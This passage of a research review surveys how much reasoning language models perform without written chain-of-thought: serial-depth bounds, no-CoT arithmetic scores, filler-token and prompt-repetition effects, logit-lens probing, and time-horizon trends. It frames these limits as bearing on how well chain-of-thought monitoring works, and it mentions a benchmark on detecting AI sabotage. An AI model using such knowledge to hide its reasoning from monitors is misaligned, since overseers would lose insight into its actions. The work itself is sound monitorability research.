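where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the input length adds only 60. Among the open models that reason in ordinary text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly over the years.

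These numbers are much larger than a permutation product requires. Sheffield and colleagues allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one operation can multiply two elements of A5. A circuit that multiplies neighboring factors in rounds could then multiply 131,072 factors with a depth of only 17. A bound of 5,160 therefore can't show that a model needs written steps for any A5 product that fits in its input. The necessity theorem gives a stronger result for long sequences because it accounts for how a transformer uses its depth. Much of that depth goes into adding up long lists of numbers. Majority gates can do this addition in a few steps, but if the assumption holds, it can't be turned into a general way of multiplying permutations.

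Showing that a model needs to write takes both an upper bound on depth and a task that requires more sequential steps than the bound allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning as a candidate, because under widely believed conjectures some planning problems have no low-depth circuit. But nobody knows how many sequential steps a real problem of a given size requires.

Depth is more useful for comparing designs. If the 60-layer model fed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times before writing a token, its depth would rise from about 5,000 to about 5 million. Looping the same layers would multiply the depth by the number of loops. The measure also has flaws. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an artifact of long series of very small calculations. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which uses Gated DeltaNet layers.

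Outsiders depend on what developers disclose about closed models. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Since the models between them may have been shallower than GPT-4, Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They consider greater depth a plausible reason why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but there isn't enough public evidence to establish the cause.

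## Recent models answering new problems without written steps

Researchers have to test each model to learn which problems it can solve without writing, because the limits on opaque serial depth are too loose to settle this. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research tested models on randomly generated arithmetic problems. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* rebuilds his task and reports results for 13 models on the same 1,000 problems.

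Each problem is an expression with five to seven nested operations on integers from −99 to 99. A made-up example is (((17 − 42) × 3 + 88) mod 9) × 2. The intermediate results are −25, −75, 13 and 4, and the answer is 8. There are about 62 trillion ways to choose six numbers from this range, before counting the choice of operations, so a model could have memorized only a negligible share of the answers. The researchers also had the models multiply two four-digit numbers, for which there are 81 million possible pairs.

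The table gives accuracy in percent for nine of the models. The prompts contained ten solved examples without steps.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 33.2 |
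| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 99.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 42.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost twice as many of the nested arithmetic problems as Kimi K2.5, but Kimi scored 20 points higher on multiplication. Whether a problem needs written reasoning therefore depends on the combination of task and model. It can also change quickly between versions of a model. Nested arithmetic would have been a reasonable example of a task that usually needs written steps for GPT-5.2, but apparently not for GPT-5.5.

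Some of the nested problems are easier than their number of operations suggests. If the generator rounds toward zero, dividing one random number by another gives 0 about half the time. Multiplying by that 0 also gives 0, so a model can skip the rest of the product. Scores near 10%, such as GLM-5's, may come largely from these easy problems. Testing a rule that always answers 0 would show how common they are, but no rule of this kind could explain a score of 99.8%.

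### Stopping a model from writing

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning setting, asked for only a number, and began each reply with the word "Answer:" so that the model would answer without writing steps first. The interfaces for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 don't let users begin the reply, so for those models the researchers could only discard responses that contained reasoning.

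Discarding responses that contain written reasoning can inflate a model's score, because the model is more likely to write out steps when a problem is hard. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to count before answering. It added reasoning to 61% of its responses and got 67.4% of the others right. When the researchers supplied the counting and the word "Answer:" themselves, the model almost never reasoned in writing, and its accuracy was 57.0%.

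The scores for Opus 4.6 are even less certain. When it had to do its own counting, it wrote out reasoning in 90.4% of its responses, which the researchers discarded, and it got 90.7% of the rest right. Its true no-CoT accuracy could be anywhere from about 9%, if it would have failed all the discarded problems without written reasoning, to about 99%, if it would have solved them all. GPT-5.5's score of 99.8% is a fair measure of its no-CoT accuracy only if the researchers discarded few of its responses.

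An unsuitable prompt can cause the opposite error, making a model seem to need written steps when it doesn't. Without solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got none of the four-digit multiplications right. With ten examples, it got 90.6% right when the researchers ran it on their own machines and 99.3% through a commercial service. On nested arithmetic, the same model scored 0.9% locally and 18.9% through the service.

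### Repeating the question and adding filler

Stating the problem twice in the prompt can also raise no-CoT accuracy. A language model processes a prompt from left to right, and its internal state at each token can draw only on earlier tokens. If a list comes before the question, the model can't use the question when it first processes the list. It can when it processes the second copy of the list, because the first copy of the question comes earlier in the prompt.

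Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven models available in early 2025. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses.

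Repeating the prompt produced one of the largest gains on a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 21% with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily have concluded that the model needs to count in writing. When the models could reason in writing, repetition made little difference. Leviathan and colleagues point out that models trained to reason often begin by restating the request. Part of the measured benefit of written reasoning may therefore come from rereading the question rather than working out intermediate results.

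Some later models do better when the researcher adds filler tokens to the prompt. The filler is the same for every problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, so it contains no information about any particular answer. In 2023, rows of periods brought no benefit, and Leviathan and colleagues also found none when they padded prompts with periods. But on nested arithmetic, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 51.0% to 61.7%. With 1,000 problems, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so these gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

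The effect of filler depends on its content and position, as well as on the model and the task. None of the seven open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points on nested arithmetic, although DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication. Opus 4.5 gained nothing on nested arithmetic when the filler came before the question. For Qwen3.5-397B, filler made of animal names lowered multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote long outputs. A researcher who tries only one filler may therefore miss a gain or mistake a formatting failure for an inability to calculate.

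These gains are consistent with the argument by He and colleagues that filler adds no depth, because a model may be able to do a few operations in a row within a single pass.

### Intermediate results during filler

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for signs of such computation inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their generated tasks gives a list of invented variables, some of them irrelevant. For example, if bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? The model has to work out that cad is 79 before it can reach the answer, 129. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

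The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's internal states at the filler positions. In 82% of the problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the value corresponding to cad was one of the two strongest numbers they recovered. This shows that the value was present but doesn't show that the model used it.

To test that, they took pairs of problems with the same final calculation but different values of the middle variable, and replaced the model's stored states at the filler positions in one problem with those from the other. The other problem's answer typically ranked 236th among the model's candidates before the replacement and 15th after it. The model's answer changed in 35% of pairs but matched the other problem's answer in only 6%. These states therefore influence the answer, though the model also gets information by other routes. Merin had found almost no such influence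 in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which worked without filler.

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, which are the easiest kind to find with this method. Their evidence for latent computation is good for these tasks and models, but higher accuracy with filler isn't enough to show latent computation in others. In a test on Qwen3-235B, filler raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and the gain was almost the same when researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, so that computation on the problem couldn't have happened there. The extra tokens may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

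### From accuracy to a time horizon

Scores on nested arithmetic and logic puzzles are hard to compare. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff put different tasks on a common scale, the time people need to solve them. A model's time horizon is the human solving time at which the model succeeds on half the tasks. METR had introduced this measure for models that can write out their reasoning.

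To find the horizon, they fit a logistic curve to the model's results, which has the form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human solving time, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly accuracy falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of three minutes and b is 1. It would then solve 75% of one-minute problems and 25% of nine-minute problems. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't divide problems into those that need written steps and those that don't.

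Ward and colleagues applied the method to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, software tool use and AI safety. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. The horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days.

Forecasts vary widely across this interval. If GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon kept doubling every 373 days, it would reach about 12 minutes after two years. It would reach 6 minutes at the slow end of the interval and about an hour at the fast end.

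Human solving time is also an imperfect measure of how much serial computation a problem requires. The estimates assume that people have a calculator, paper and a pencil, so multiplying two four-digit numbers takes them only seconds, although it takes many steps by hand. A model that fails at this multiplication therefore counts as failing a very short task.

Alternatively, the researchers measured each problem by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used to solve it in eight attempts. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon had doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days. This measure avoids estimates of human time but depends on how o3-mini reasons. The interval also leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

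METR found that the horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days for models that can write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. The trends with and without written reasoning come from different kinds of tasks, so their exact ratio is uncertain. If the comparison is roughly right, models can solve more problems without writing than before, but the range of problems they can solve only by writing is also growing.

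### Objections to the time horizon

Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, estimated many of the human times. The researchers already had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. They report that the trend is about the same when they use only questions with measured times. The doubling time is then 349 days, but the interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days, so the measured times alone are consistent with a doubling anywhere from about every six months to every five years.

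Critics also object that a few datasets have too much influence. The main analysis includes only short answers, and just one of its benchmarks has tasks that take people more than half an hour. In that benchmark, a model has to detect sabotage by another AI system. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of under a minute and on tasks of about an hour, but poorly on five-minute tasks, which doesn't fit the steady decline the curve assumes.

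The researchers reply that they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly redrawn sets of benchmarks, and that leaving out any one benchmark doesn't change their conclusions. These checks are good evidence against the concern that one dataset produces the trend, but they can't make up for the lack of varied long tasks. The forecast of a 25-minute horizon by 2030 falls in a range where there is little to test.

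Long outputs raise a different problem, because a model can reason inside the answer. A model writing a program can put its plan in comments or in code the program never uses. The researchers therefore left tasks with long outputs out of the main trend. When they added these tasks, with prompts that forbade comments and planning, the doubling time shortened somewhat and the newest models' horizons rose. The rise may reflect real no-CoT ability, but each command a model issues also becomes text it can read before issuing the next, so these tasks don't cleanly test what it can do without writing.

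Ward and colleagues describe their horizon as a lower bound, because reasoning models rarely have to give such short answers and better prompts might help them. The results with repetition and filler support this. But recall could make the horizon longer than it would be if models relied only on unwritten reasoning.

### Published problems and new ones

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall. They believe the horizon still mostly tracks reasoning, though imperfectly, because many other questions require a lot of it. They also withhold their datasets from the public so that developers don't train on them, which protects new questions but not those that were already public.

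Models can't always rely on recall to solve published problems. He and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on public problems from AIME, a difficult American math competition. Without the content of its written reasoning, the model solved none of them, so recall apparently helped little. Generated arithmetic problems give cleaner evidence than published ones, but only about arithmetic.

Early indications gave GPT-6 Astra a no-CoT horizon of 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, and wrote new questions to find out. One question is which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming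 it.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on all 24 prompts, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Subramani no longer strongly suspects contamination and leans toward the explanation that Astra passes its internal state through some of its layers repeatedly.

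Astra's 20% on the longest version may be guessing. If most surnames have four to nine letters, a model that picks one of the six matching elements at random would be right about 17% of the time. The 100% and 70% scores are more convincing, but each comes from 20 to 50 runs of a single question, so they measure how consistently Astra answers that question rather than how often it would answer similar ones correctly. Testing it on hundreds of generated chains would give a better estimate of its success rate.

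The new questions also show why a single time horizon can mislead. Subramani estimates that people who know the facts would need less than two minutes for the factual questions that Astra sometimes misses. A model could therefore solve many 30-minute mathematics problems without written steps and still need written steps for some questions that take people less than two minutes.

### Adjusting the difficulty

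If a generator's difficulty is fixed, the test stops being informative once a model solves nearly all or nearly none of the problems. GPT-5.5's 99.8% on nested arithmetic doesn't show how many operations it would take to make the model fail. Kimi K2 scored so low on Brauer and colleagues' equations that an effect of filler would have been hard to see. They made the problems easier for it by setting every multiplier to 2 and using smaller constants. This made the effect visible, but Kimi's accuracy on this task can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's.

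A model's score at one difficulty doesn't reliably predict its score on longer problems. Suppose each operation succeeds independently with the same probability, and the problems average six operations. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 45.8% would then fall to about 21% at 12 operations and 2% at 30, while GPT-5.5 would still score 99% at 30. But a model that can carry out only a limited number of steps in one pass might be almost perfect up to some length and then fail abruptly, so the researcher has to generate longer problems and test the model on them.

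A better design increases the difficulty until accuracy without written steps falls to the guessing baseline, then checks that accuracy with written steps is still high. The number of operations alone is a poor way to set difficulty, because a model can merge some operations, as it could in arithmetic chains without subtracted variables. The generator should control how many steps the model can't compute without an earlier result, and it should limit problems in which a zero makes the rest of the expression irrelevant.

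A stronger model can depend on written reasoning about as much as a weaker one across a whole benchmark. Of the four open models that He and colleagues tested on MATH-500, the largest solved the most problems without its reasoning, but it lost about as many points as the smaller ones when that reasoning was removed. Without writing, the larger models could solve some problems that the smaller ones couldn't, but they also solved harder problems when they could write.

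Old no-CoT scores therefore can't serve as the baseline for a new model, even on the same generator. The researcher has to measure the baseline again with solved examples, repeated questions and several kinds of filler. The best prompt has to be chosen on separate problems so that luck doesn't inflate the result. The researcher should also report the number of discarded responses with each score. For GPT-5.5, counting from 1 to 100 raised the measured accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 98.5% to 100%, so the next test of that model has to start with larger numbers.
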